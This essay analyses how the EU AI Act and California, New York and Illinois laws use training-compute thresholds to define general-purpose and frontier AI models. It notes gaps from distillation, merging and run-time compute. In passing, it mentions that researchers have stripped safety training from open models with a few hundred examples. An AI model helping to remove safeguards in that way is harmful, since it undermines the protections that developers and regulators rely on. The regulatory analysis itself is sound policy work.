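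The last phrase excludes models that developers use for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. Other articles exempt models that exist solely for scientific research, along with most testing before release. A university can therefore train a very large model to study how it learns without taking on any of these duties.

However, a model can count as placed on the market even if no one sells it. Under the Commission's guidelines, this happens when its developer uses it internally for something essential to a product or service for others, or in a way that affects people's rights in the EU. A bank that trains a general-purpose model and uses it to assess loan applications would have placed it on the market.

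AI laboratories are a harder case. Suppose a laboratory never releases its strongest model but uses it to write much of the code for a chatbot that it sells. Without the model, the chatbot would still exist, but it would have come later or been worse. The guidelines don't explain whether that makes the model "essential". The recital points towards covering the most capable models anyway, because it says models with systemic risk should "always" be subject to the relevant obligations, but a recital can't override the exceptions in the articles.

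### From a billion parameters to 10^23

Developers, many of them small, have to work out for themselves whether the definition covers their models. According to recital 98 of the Act, a model with at least a billion parameters that was trained on "a large amount of data" using self-supervision should count as general, but the recital doesn't specify how much data is large.

In April 2025, the EU AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* proposed training compute, which reflects both parameters and data, as the criterion for a general-purpose model. The office had considered benchmarks, which are standard tests of what a model can do, but found them "too immature" to rely on. It also wanted a criterion that small developers could check easily.

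The Commission published the final guidelines in July 2025 and formally adopted them that November. They are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. Several things had changed since the draft:

| | April 2025 draft | Final guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | More than 10^22 FLOP | More than 10^23 FLOP |
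| Output | Text or images | Language, as text or speech, or images or video made from text |
| Legal effect | A presumption that evidence can rebut | An "indicative criterion" with exceptions in both directions |
| When a company that modifies a model becomes its provider | Above about 3 × 10^21 FLOP | Above a third of the original model's training compute |

The Commission raised the compute threshold tenfold because it had changed its sample. Several of the billion-parameter models it examined took less than 10^23 FLOP to train, but academic groups and research non-profits had trained them only for research, and the Commission decided they didn't represent the models the Act should cover. Seven of the eight models in the final list are above the new threshold, though an image generator exceeds it by only about 8%. The model below the threshold has 3.8 billion parameters, the most in the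 list.

The new line implies a meaning for "a large amount of data". By the rule of thumb for dense language models, a model with a billion parameters reaches 10^23 FLOP after about 17 trillion tokens:

10^23 / (6 × 10^9) ≈ 1.7 × 10^13 tokens

The draft line would have required only 1.7 trillion tokens. Larger models need far fewer, and one with 70 billion parameters crosses the final line after about 240 billion tokens.

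Reaching the threshold of 10^23 operations would take about 56,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s running at half their peak speed. At an assumed rental price of $2.50 per chip-hour, that is $140,000, so the threshold separates serious commercial projects from small experiments but doesn't single out the large AI companies.

The weak point in the Commission's reasoning is the link between a billion parameters and generality, which it took as given from the recital. Its sample shows only how much compute developers typically use for models of about that size, not that models become general at that point, and the annex with the calculations includes no test results.

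### Why the type of output matters

A compute threshold alone would cover many narrow models, such as large weather models. The Commission therefore added a condition on the type of output. In its view, language models can do more kinds of task than other models because they use language to communicate, store knowledge and reason. The Commission counts speech as language and code as text.

Including image and video generators is harder to justify. The Commission concedes that they typically have a narrower range of capabilities than language models. A model that can draw any subject arguably still performs only one kind of task. The Commission relies on recital 99, which lists images and video among the kinds of content that large generative models can flexibly produce, so the legislators had in effect already made this choice.

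A model that generates no language, images or video normally falls outside the definition, however dangerous it is. Suppose a company uses 10^24 FLOP to train a model only to design proteins, and the model turns out to be useful for making toxins. It could qualify only if it could perform an exceptionally wide range of tasks, and protein design is too narrow. A law about dangerous biology would need to cover this model, but the definition is meant to identify models that many other products will depend on.

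### The Commission's examples

The guidelines apply the criterion to ten cases. The results are easier to compare side by side:

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Meets the criterion? | General-purpose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from a broad range of internet text | 10^24 | Yes | Likely |
| Writes text but can't do many tasks | 10^22 | No | No |
| Transcribes speech | 10^24 | Yes | No |
| Reads text aloud | 10^24 | Yes | No |
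| Makes music from prompts and lyrics | 10^24 | Yes | No |
| Makes sound effects and some poor speech | 10^24 | Yes | No |
| Sharpens images | 10^24 | Yes | No |
| Fills in missing parts of images | 10^24 | Yes | No |
| Plays chess or video games | 10^24 | No | No |
| Models the weather or physical systems | 10^24 | No | No |

A transcription model, for example, produces text and exceeds the compute threshold tenfold, so the criterion points towards including it. But the Commission excludes it because it does only one job. The sound-effects model can speak, but its speech isn't coherent over even a short conversation, so it isn't competent at using language.

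The two image-editing examples don't quite fit the final criterion. A tool that sharpens a photograph doesn't make images from text, yet the Commission treats it as meeting the criterion because it "can generate images". That was the wording of the April draft, and the Commission seems to have carried the reasoning over. The mismatch doesn't change the outcome, since such a tool is too narrow to be general.

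The Commission chose easy examples for its guidelines. Every excluded model above 10^23 FLOP does one thing, and the included model was trained on much of the internet. The draft had a harder example, a model trained only on code. The AI Office thought a developer might get such a model excluded because coding is a narrow set of tasks. The final guidelines omit this example without giving a reason. Coding now looks much less narrow, because a model that writes and runs code can also analyse data, build a website or look for security holes. A company with such a model would be unwise to assume that it is out of scope.

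In *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*, the law firm Bird & Bird stresses that the test is still the range of tasks a model can perform, and that the criterion is only an indication of it. That is the correct legal reading, but it leaves the developer of an unusual model with the vague phrase that the criterion was supposed to clarify.

### Who counts as the provider after a change

The duties fall on a model's provider, which is normally the company that develops it, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. Companies often adapt other companies' models, usually by fine-tuning them (training them a little further on new data). The Commission thinks a company should become the provider of the modified model only if it has significantly changed the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicator of a significant change is whether the modification used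 more than a third of the original model's training compute.

If the original model took 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, the threshold for the modifier is 10^24 FLOP of further training, ten times the criterion for a general-purpose model.

For dense language models, the rule comes down to a comparison of data. Training compute is about 6 × parameters × tokens, and the number of parameters usually stays the same when a company fine-tunes all of a model. The six and the parameters cancel out:

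compute for the modification / original compute ≈ new tokens / original tokens

A company that adapts a model trained on 15 trillion tokens would therefore have to use more than 5 trillion tokens of its own. A law firm that fine-tunes the model on 10 billion tokens of contracts uses one five-hundredth of that amount.

The April draft set the same fixed threshold, about 3 × 10^21 FLOP, for every model without systemic risk. Training a ten-billion-parameter model on 50 billion new tokens would have just reached the threshold, while training a one-billion-parameter model on the same data would have reached only a tenth of it. The Commission switched to a proportion so that the same change to a large model and a small one would have the same legal effect.

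Modifiers may not know how much compute the original developer used. If they can't reasonably find out or estimate it, the Commission substitutes a third of the relevant legal threshold:

- about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if the original is a model with systemic risk, a class that the Act presumes to begin at 10^25
- about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP for any other general-purpose model

The fallback can be much stricter than the normal rule. In the example above, a modifier that didn't know the original took 3 × 10^24 FLOP would face a threshold of 3.3 × 10^22, about a thirtieth of the normal one. If it used 10^23 FLOP, it would count as a provider, but a company that knew the original figure and did identical work would not. Modifiers therefore have a good reason to ask how much compute the original took.

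A modifier that becomes a provider must document only its own changes and the new data it used. But if the original model had systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified model does too, and the modifier must notify the Commission and meet the duties concerning those risks. The Commission says that few modifications may currently be large enough to make the modifier a provider.

Researchers have removed the safety training from open models with a few hundred examples, which takes far less than a third of the original compute, so the amount of training is a poor guide to this kind of change. The broader test, a significant change in systemic risk, might cover such a modifier. But in its published answers to common questions, the European Commission describes the one-third line as the specific circumstance in which a modifier becomes a provider. That makes it hard to cover dangerous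 changes that need little compute.

The one-third rule applies only to companies other than the original provider. When the original provider keeps training its own model, the Commission treats the result as the same model, from the start of the large initial training run until the model goes out of use. The provider has to keep its documentation up to date but doesn't have to start again with each version.

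A company can also become a model's provider without changing the model. If a developer outside the EU has clearly ruled out use of its model in the EU, but a customer sells a product containing the model there, the customer becomes the model's provider.

### What providers have to do

The provider of any general-purpose model must:

- keep technical documentation of how it trained and tested the model, and give it to the AI Office on request
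- tell companies that build on the model what it can and can't do
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including respecting publishers' refusals to let others use their work
- publish a summary of the content it used for training
- appoint a representative in the EU if it is based elsewhere

These duties are mostly paperwork, and none of them limits what a model may do. Only providers of models with systemic risk must assess and reduce risks.

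Providers of open-source models are exempt from the two documentation duties and from appointing a representative, unless the model has systemic risk. The reasoning is that anyone can inspect a model whose weights and design are public. But published weights reveal little about the training data, so these providers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of that data.

Many models that people call open don't qualify for the Act's open-source exemptions. The licence has to let anyone use, modify and pass on the model. This rules out research-only licences and those that require large companies to ask for separate permission, a term Meta has used for its Llama models. A model also doesn't qualify if its provider charges for it or offers it only on a website that carries adverts. The provider may sell optional support, and the licence may forbid uses that would seriously endanger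 public safety.

Providers can show that they comply by following an official code of practice or by explaining what they have done instead. The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but providers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Because the Commission counts later versions from the same provider as the same model, the longer deadline seems to apply to updated versions of those models too.

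### The 2026 amendments

The regulation that postponed the high-risk rules neither suspends nor delays the rules on general-purpose models, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which marks the additions and deletions in the Act's text, shows no change to Article 3(63). The Commission published guidance on high-risk systems and transparency in 2026, but DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union* lists no newer guidelines on the scope of the model rules, so the 10^23 and one-third thresholds still appear to apply.

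The Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, test models itself, order a provider to withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to providers on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

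### Is a sharp line on generality a mistake?

The definition drew heavy criticism as soon as the final text appeared, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). In *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024) doubted whether the rules could be enforced and would last as the technology changed. The 10^23 criterion partly answers these criticisms by giving developers a measurable threshold, but it has its own problems.

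Generality is a matter of degree, so any line will separate models that are almost the same. A language model trained with 9 × 10^22 FLOP can probably do nearly everything that one trained with 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP can do. This is a minor problem, because the provider of the model above the line only has to produce a few more documents and a copyright policy.

Small distilled models are a more serious problem. Distillation trains a small "student" model to imitate the outputs of a large "teacher". Suppose a student with a billion parameters learns from 5 trillion tokens. That takes about 3 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a third of the 10^23 FLOP threshold. Training the teacher may have taken 10^25 FLOP, but none of that counts toward this threshold, which includes only compute that directly updates the student's parameters. Yet the student may translate, summarise and chat better than an older model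 that is well above the threshold.

The gap may not exist if the same company made both models. The Commission lists distillation among the ways a provider develops a model, and it treats everything the provider derives from its large training run as the same model. On that reading, a provider's own small versions are general-purpose because the large one is. Another company that trains a student on the teacher's published outputs has made a new model, whose compute count starts from zero.

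Compute also measures how much a model learned but not how varied its training material was. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP on nothing but court judgments would meet the criterion, just as a model trained on most of the internet would.

The Commission replies to all these objections that the criterion can be rebutted in both directions. The developer of the court-judgment model can argue that it does too few tasks to count as general-purpose, and the Commission can treat a distilled model below the threshold as general-purpose if it does many tasks well.

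In practice this works better for models above the line than for those below it. A developer above the line has a good reason to argue that its model is narrow, but one below it gains nothing by announcing that its model is unexpectedly general. It doesn't have to notify anyone either, so the AI Office would need to find the model and test it. The guidelines set out a procedure for disputing whether a model has systemic risk, but none for disputing whether it is general-purpose. Whoever raises that question has to answer it using the same undefined words, "wide" and "distinct". The Commission has left open using benchmarks later, which would help most with small models that are better than their compute suggests.

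### A definition without customers

Article 3(63) classifies a model by what it can do, regardless of which products buyers would substitute for it. A hospital that wants its doctors' dictated notes typed up could buy a transcription model or a general model that also understands speech. If enough buyers would switch between the two, they belong in the same market. But only the general model falls under Article 3(63), even if the hospital would use it just for transcription.

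Products that don't compete can also fall on the same side of the line. A teenager with a homework app and an engineer who runs a downloaded model on her company's servers would never swap products, yet both may rely on general-purpose models. In their lawsuit against OpenAI, X Corp. and xAI left coding assistants out of the chatbot market because those assistants serve a single purpose. Many of them run on general-purpose models, whose makers still have duties under the Act.

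The definition does not depend on market power. A provider with a handful of customers has the same basic duties as OpenAI, and a model keeps its status when its users leave for a competitor. This makes the scope much more stable than a market definition, but the basic duties do not depend on how many people use a model or what they use it for. The maker of the model behind the assistant used by the woman who is moving has to document the model and summarise its training data, but none of the basic duties concerns how the assistant responds when she talks about her break-up.

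## Compute thresholds in EU and US law

The basic duties in the EU AI Act are mostly paperwork, but the Act demands more from providers of the most capable general-purpose models, which it calls models "with systemic risk". These providers must also test their models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act identifies these models mainly by their training compute. American legislators also use compute to identify the models that worry them most, but their threshold is ten times higher.

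### The EU's presumption

Under Article 51 of the Act, a model has systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced general-purpose models. The Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after the model crosses the threshold or the provider learns that it will. Providers usually know in advance because training runs of this size take a lot of planning.

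A provider can use the notification to rebut the presumption by showing that its model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The Commission can reject the argument if the evidence is weak, and the word "exceptionally" suggests that few attempts will succeed. However, the threshold is fixed at 10^25 FLOP, while the definition of systemic risk depends on the most advanced models, which keep changing. In early 2024, a model trained with 10^25 FLOP was close to the best in the world. A model trained with the same amount today may be far behind, and its provider could reasonably argue that it no longer matches the most advanced models.

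The Commission can also put a model below 10^25 FLOP into the class, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. It considers the model's size, training data, benchmark results and reach, among other things. The Act presumes wide reach if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model. A model above the threshold can also end up outside the class.

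### Ten times higher in the United States

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, required developers of models above a threshold of 10^26 operations to tell the government about their training plans, how they protected the weights and how the models performed in safety tests. The order asked the Commerce Department to work out a better technical definition and used 10^26 in the meantime.

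It also set a much lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. That would have covered the protein-design model in the earlier example, which the EU's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out.

Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, found no model known to exceed the order's main threshold of 10^26 operations at the end of December 2024. President Trump revoked the order less than a month later, on 20 January 2025 (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*).

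By then California had tried to put the same threshold into law. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, and in his veto message he questioned whether regulation should depend on the cost and amount of computation or on a system's actual risks. A year later he signed SB 53, which also sets the threshold at 10^26. The bills differ mainly in what they require of developers. SB 1047 would have required them to be able to shut their models down, while SB 53 mostly requires them to publish information and report incidents.

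SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a "foundation model" trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. A foundation model is trained on a broad data set, is designed to produce general output and can adapt to a wide range of tasks. The definition therefore excludes a weather model, however much compute was used to train it.

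New York adopted the same definition in a January 2026 bill amending its RAISE Act (New York State Senate, 2026). Illinois became the third state to use it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

The three state laws have a second tier for "large frontier developers", whose revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. Every frontier developer must publish a short report with each new model, covering topics such as its intended uses, and must report serious safety incidents within 15 days in California and 72 hours in the other two states. Large developers must also publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from their internal use of models. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures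 Act* adds yearly independent audits from 2028.

In these laws, "catastrophic risk" covers only a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage, because a model helped with a weapon of mass destruction, committed a serious crime without supervision or escaped its developer's control. This part of the law does not protect a person who confides in an assistant about a break-up, however large the model.

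| | EU AI Act | 2023 US order | California, New York and Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for biological models | 10^26 operations |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Count | Unclear | Count |
| Generating synthetic training data | Counts | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| A harmless model above the threshold | Provider can rebut the presumption | No exception | No exception for a foundation model |
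| A dangerous model below it | Commission can designate it | Outside, unless the government changed the definition | Outside the definition |
| Company size | Not part of the test | Not part of the test | Decides which duties apply |

### What counts towards the total

After the main training run, called pre-training, developers improve a model with fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Whether a law counts the compute used in this later work has become much more important since legislators first wrote these thresholds.

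Heim and Koessler gave three reasons for leaving fine-tuning compute out of the count. The evidence linking compute to capability was about pre-training, fine-tuning usually added only about 1% to the compute, and developers fine-tune so often that they would constantly have to recalculate the total. The second reason is now much weaker. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, a 2025 essay written with members of a Google DeepMind policy team, reported that the compute for training models to reason was growing about tenfold every three to five months, while pre-training compute grew four to five times a year. At those rates, reasoning training that starts at 10% of pre-training compute would catch up with it in four to seven months. Growth that fast can't last, but the state laws were right to count this compute.

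As a compromise, Pistillo and Villalobos propose counting fine-tuning only when it totals more than 15% of the original compute. They chose 15% because they estimate it is about the smallest increase that reliably improves a model's general abilities. Smaller amounts of fine-tuning, such as the training that makes a model polite, would be exempt.

Suppose a developer trains a model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP and then improves it three times, using 5 × 10^24 FLOP each time. Under the state laws the total is 1.05 × 10^26, so the third round makes it a frontier model. The 15% rule gives the same answer, because the three rounds total 1.5 × 10^25, which is more than 15% of the original (1.35 × 10^25). If the developer counted only pre-training, the model would stay below the threshold however often the developer improved it.

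The compute behind merged models is harder to count. Developers can combine two fine-tuned versions of a model by averaging their weights, which takes almost no compute. If the original took 8 × 10^25 FLOP and each version added 1.5 × 10^25, each version totals 9.5 × 10^25, below the American threshold of 10^26. The merged model draws on the original training and both rounds of fine-tuning, a total of 1.1 × 10^26. The state laws count compute used for "other material modifications" to an earlier model, but they don't specify whether a merged model's total includes the training of both versions or only the compute used to average them.

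Another problem arises when one company fine-tunes a model that another company trained. *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them* (Curl, 2025) gives the example of Airbnb, which relies heavily on Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba that anyone can download. If Airbnb fine-tuned a Qwen model for customer service, and that model was above the compute threshold, Airbnb might technically become a large frontier developer. It might not know this, because Alibaba hasn't disclosed how much compute it used to train Qwen.

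Airbnb could argue that it falls outside California's and New York's definitions of a frontier developer. These definitions cover a person who trains a frontier model and who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the threshold. On the most natural reading, the company itself must have used, or intend to use, that much compute. Illinois worded its definition more loosely, so the point is less clear there. The EU addresses this directly with its one-third rule for modified models.

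But if the law excludes Airbnb, it also excludes a start-up that makes a powerful downloadable model more dangerous with a little more training. Curl therefore suggests counting the total compute but covering only companies with a substantial AI development business. That would separate Google from Airbnb, though the law would need to define "substantial".

### Why legislators chose compute

*Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, an essay in Dean Ball's newsletter Hyperdimensional, compares compute thresholds to standard units such as the kilogram. Ball, who co-authored the proposal to regulate by company, argues that states like things they can count, and that FLOP gave them a way to sort AI models without understanding each one. He meant this as a criticism, but being easy to count is an advantage in a scope rule.

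Heim and Koessler argue that because compute can be estimated early, a developer can put security in place before there is a model to steal. Outsiders can also check the figure without seeing the training data or the model's design. Compute is hard to manipulate, too. A developer can tune a model to do badly on a particular test, but using less compute with the same methods generally produces a worse model. Because compute is expensive, a high threshold also spares universities and small firms. Heim and Koessler estimate that, at 2024 prices, the chips cost about $7 million for 10^25 operations and about $70 million for 10^26.

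The link between compute and ability comes from scaling laws, which are patterns that researchers found by training many models of different sizes. Developers measure a language model's prediction errors with a number called the loss, and the loss falls smoothly as compute rises. In the version that Pistillo and Villalobos use, it falls roughly like this:

loss ∝ compute^(−0.15)

Using ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.15), or about 0.71, which is a 29% reduction. Doubling the compute reduces the loss by about 10%.

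A lower loss usually means a more capable model on average, but a regulator can't infer from it which abilities have improved. Some abilities seem to appear suddenly, and on a few tasks larger models did worse than smaller ones, at least for a while. Ability is an even weaker predictor of danger, because danger also depends on who uses a model and how well society can defend itself. Compute therefore predicts risk only through its effects on loss and ability, and each step in that prediction is inexact.

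This is why Heim and Koessler want compute to be only a first filter. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* also describes it as a "regulatory trigger" for closer scrutiny. Heim and Koessler compare it to the user threshold in the Digital Services Act, where having 45 million users triggers a risk assessment even though a popular service isn't necessarily harmful.

### How many models are above the thresholds?

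Pistillo and Villalobos used Epoch AI's database to count about 20 models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2024. The number must be much higher now, but any count is an estimate because many developers don't publish their training compute.

Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reported in 2026 that "only a handful" of models exceeded the American threshold of 10^26. The law firm cited projections that about 30 models would exceed it by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

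If those projections are right, the states' threshold will soon no longer single out frontier models. A law's scope could grow, for example, from the best five models in the world to the best 200 without any change to its text. The revenue test would limit the number of companies with the heaviest duties, but not the number of models covered.

### The same ability for less compute

Sara Hooker, then head of the AI company Cohere's research lab, made the best-known case against these rules in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changing quickly, and that thresholds don't account for many techniques that greatly improve a model without adding to its training FLOP. She recommended adjusting thresholds as the field changes and combining them with other measures of risk. Cohere, which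 has a commercial interest in the question, argues much the same in *The Limits of Thresholds*, saying that compute, capability and risk are different things.

One of Hooker's examples was Aya 23, a model with 8 billion parameters that beat BLOOM, an older model with 176 billion. This is weaker evidence against compute thresholds than it seems, because a small model can take as much compute to train as a large one if it learns from far more text. Heim and Koessler replied that her paper lacked nuance about what the thresholds are for, since a threshold used as a filter can miss some models and still be useful. That is a good answer if the thresholds miss few dangerous models.

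The most predictable gap comes from better training methods. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* puts the improvement at a doubling of efficiency about every 16 months. On that figure, a model as capable as one trained with 10^26 operations in October 2023, when Biden signed his order, would need only about 1.9 × 10^25 in December 2026:

10^26 / 2^(38/16) ≈ 1.9 × 10^25

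It would be far below the American threshold but still above the EU's. Chips have also become cheaper. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the computation a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years, which is an increase of about 2.8 times over the same 38 months. Together, the two trends would cut a $70 million training bill to about $5 million.

The Chinese company DeepSeek said it trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 14.8 trillion tokens, using 37 billion of the model's parameters for each token. By the usual rule of thumb, that is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Epoch AI reports that the reinforcement learning used to build the reasoning model R1-Zero from V3 took about a fifth as much compute again. This training raised the model's score on a hard mathematics exam from 10% to 71%. The total, about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, is less than half the EU's threshold and a twenty-fifth of the American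 one. Yet DeepSeek's R1, a closely related model, rivalled OpenAI's best public reasoning model when it came out.

The EU could have dealt with this by designating R1. The American definitions had no equivalent, though a draft of SB 1047 from May 2024 did. Besides models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the draft would have covered any model likely to perform as well as one trained with that much compute in 2024. The legislature dropped this clause from the final bill. The clause would have accounted for better training methods, but developers would have had to predict a model's performance before knowing whether the law applied.

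### Learning from a larger model

Distillation creates a gap that changing the compute threshold can't close. Suppose a company trains a teacher model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP, uses it to train a student model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, and releases only the student. Under the state laws, the teacher is a frontier model, but the student apparently isn't.

The duties on the teacher reduce the harm, because a large developer has to assess the risks of using its frontier models internally, even if it never releases them. But the student wouldn't need the report that must accompany each new frontier model. If another company trained the student, the teacher's developer might have no control over it.

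Distillation saves compute, but how much is uncertain. Pistillo and Villalobos suggest it can reduce compute by up to about ten times. One of their examples, MiniMA, was distilled from a version of Meta's Llama 2 using 50 times less compute. Epoch AI points out that DistilBERT, an early student model, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the compute. But some of the evidence for the tenfold figure is about how much smaller the students are, not how much less training they need. A chart in Pistillo and Villalobos's paper shows the best distilled models matching ordinary ones with 60% less compute, only a 2.5-fold saving.

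Two remedies have been proposed for distilled models that fall below the compute thresholds. A law could cover any model distilled from one above the threshold, or it could set a threshold ten times lower for distilled models, which would be 10^25 operations in the United States and 10^24 in the EU. The first rule is better because it doesn't depend on a shaky estimate of how much compute distillation saves. But it would also cover tiny models that learned very little from the larger one, so it needs a minimum size.

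New York's legislature had already passed a rule like this. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* describes a version in which a model distilled from a frontier model also counted as a frontier model if its compute cost more than $5 million. The 2026 amendments replaced that definition with California's, which doesn't mention distillation. The three states now have a common rule, but New York's earlier definition was better.

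The EU is slightly stricter. Recital 111 of its AI Act counts the compute used to generate synthetic data, so producing a teacher's answers would probably count towards the student's total. Epoch AI estimates that generating data for phi-4, a small Microsoft model, amounted to about 25% of its pre-training compute. The teacher's own training still doesn't count if another company made the teacher.

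### Thinking for longer

A developer can also improve a model's performance after training by letting it work longer on each question, or by having it try many answers and keep the best. None of the thresholds counts this run-time compute.

Epoch AI compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, a model that probably started from GPT-4o and had extra training in reasoning. With o1 set to think hard, scores rose from 48% to 77% on a test of graduate-level science and from 50% to 95% on a set of difficult mathematics problems. Epoch AI thinks the extra training took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pre-training compute, although OpenAI hasn't published the figure. Part of the gain came from o1's longer thinking at run time, but the comparison can't show how much.

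Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the usual run-time compute can improve a model about as much as training it with 100 times the compute. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP could therefore perform like one trained with 10^26. Beyond that the gains usually level off, but they continue for longer in mathematics and coding. This matters because finding security holes is largely a coding task.

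They doubt that many developers would exploit this, because serving every customer this way would be expensive. The expense matters less to someone who needs only a few answers, such as a criminal looking for a way into one bank. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP uses very roughly 10^11 FLOP to produce a token, so a 1,000-token answer takes about 10^14 FLOP. On an H100 chip rented at $2.50 an hour and running at half speed, that costs about 0.014 cents. An answer that uses a thousand times as much compute costs about 14 cents.

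One proposal is to convert unusually heavy run-time compute into its training equivalent and add it to the total. This would be hard to apply because customers often decide how long a model runs, so a downloadable model could be below the threshold on one computer and above it on another. Tools such as web search cause the same problem. A regulator would do better to test the model with good tools and plenty of time than to adjust its FLOP count.

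Adding new, untrained parameters to an existing model is easier to deal with. Pistillo and Villalobos found that this saves between 20% and 76% of the compute needed to train the larger model from scratch. The state laws would probably count the compute for both stages, but they wouldn't adjust for the saving. At a saving of 50%, a model built this way with 6 × 10^25 FLOP would match one trained from scratch with 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, but the laws wouldn't cover it.

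Compute is still useful despite these gaps. Epoch AI expects the most advanced abilities to keep appearing in the models with the largest budgets, so regulators can use a threshold to decide where to look for them first. Compute is much worse at identifying the smaller models that acquire the same abilities a year or two later, when more people have access to those abilities and some of the models will be free to download.

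### Covering the company instead

In 2025, the Carnegie Endowment published Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal to regulate companies by their yearly spending on AI, which would avoid most of this arithmetic. Such a rule would treat a company the same whether its model came from distillation, merging or a single large run, and the company couldn't escape the rule by releasing only a small student model. Epoch AI also suggests regulating organisations to avoid disputes about what counts as training compute.

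Microsoft researchers developed Orca, a 13-billion-parameter model that learned from the answers of ChatGPT and GPT-4. No compute threshold would have covered it, but any sensible threshold based on company size would have, because it would cover Microsoft.

The state laws don't go this far. They consider a company's revenue only if it has trained a model above 10^26. Revenue is also a different test from the one Ball and Ramakrishnan proposed. It is easy to check because companies already keep accounts, and counting affiliates stops a large company from moving its AI work into a small subsidiary. But revenue doesn't measure how much AI a company develops. Airbnb's revenue is far above $500 million, while Safe Superintelligence, a laboratory founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist, had raised $3 billion by the spring of 2025 without releasing a product, and its revenue would have put it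 in the lighter tier.

The original version of New York's RAISE Act was closer to the Carnegie idea. It covered developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on compute for training frontier models. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*, the amendment replaced this test with California's revenue test. A laboratory that passed the spending threshold but had no revenue would have faced the full duties before the amendment, but now faces only the basic ones.

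Any company threshold misses small developers with capable models. DeepSeek estimated that V3's final training run cost about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research, staff and chip purchases. Its parent, a hedge fund, may or may not have enough revenue to count. The Arc Institute, a research non-profit in California, trained a model called Evo 2 on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA and released it in 2025. Training used roughly 2 × 10^24 FLOP, twenty times the revoked order's threshold for biological models. As a precaution, the institute excluded viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms from the training data, but neither a company threshold nor a general compute threshold would have required this.

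California's legislators knew about this weakness and accepted it to avoid burdening small firms. SB 53 includes a finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that the state may then need more legislation. Accepting the gap is defensible while dangerous abilities appear first at the largest companies, but less so as last year's best model becomes cheaper to match.

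A law would cover more if it applied to any company above a spending threshold and to any model above a compute threshold, whoever made it. The states instead apply their heaviest duties only to companies that meet both tests, which makes the rules cheaper to administer and easier to avoid.

### Changing the numbers

The European Commission can change the 10^25 threshold through a delegated act, a type of secondary law that the European Parliament or the member states' governments can block. It can also add benchmarks and other indicators. It doesn't appear to have changed the threshold yet.

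California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year and recommend changes to the legislature. The statute doesn't let the Department update them itself, though Curl writes as if it could. An earlier version of the bill would have let the attorney general adjust the definition, but the legislature removed that power, according to an analysis for the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025). New York's regulator can suggest changes in its yearly reports from 2028, and Illinois's regulator can do the same from 2029.

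California's first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027. The California Department of Technology invited comments until 1 June 2026, according to its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, and California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* still listed no report in August. The compute threshold in all three state laws is therefore still the one that Biden's order introduced as a stopgap in 2023.

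Even regulators with the power to change the threshold would have to decide whether to raise or lower it. To keep covering only frontier models, they would have to raise it as developers use more compute. If compute grows fourfold each year, the rate that Heim and Koessler report, a threshold of 10^26 would become 1.6 × 10^27 after two years. To cover models with a particular dangerous ability, regulators would instead have to lower the threshold as training becomes more efficient. With efficiency doubling every 16 months, it would be about 3.5 × 10^25 after two years, some 45 times lower than the threshold for frontier models.

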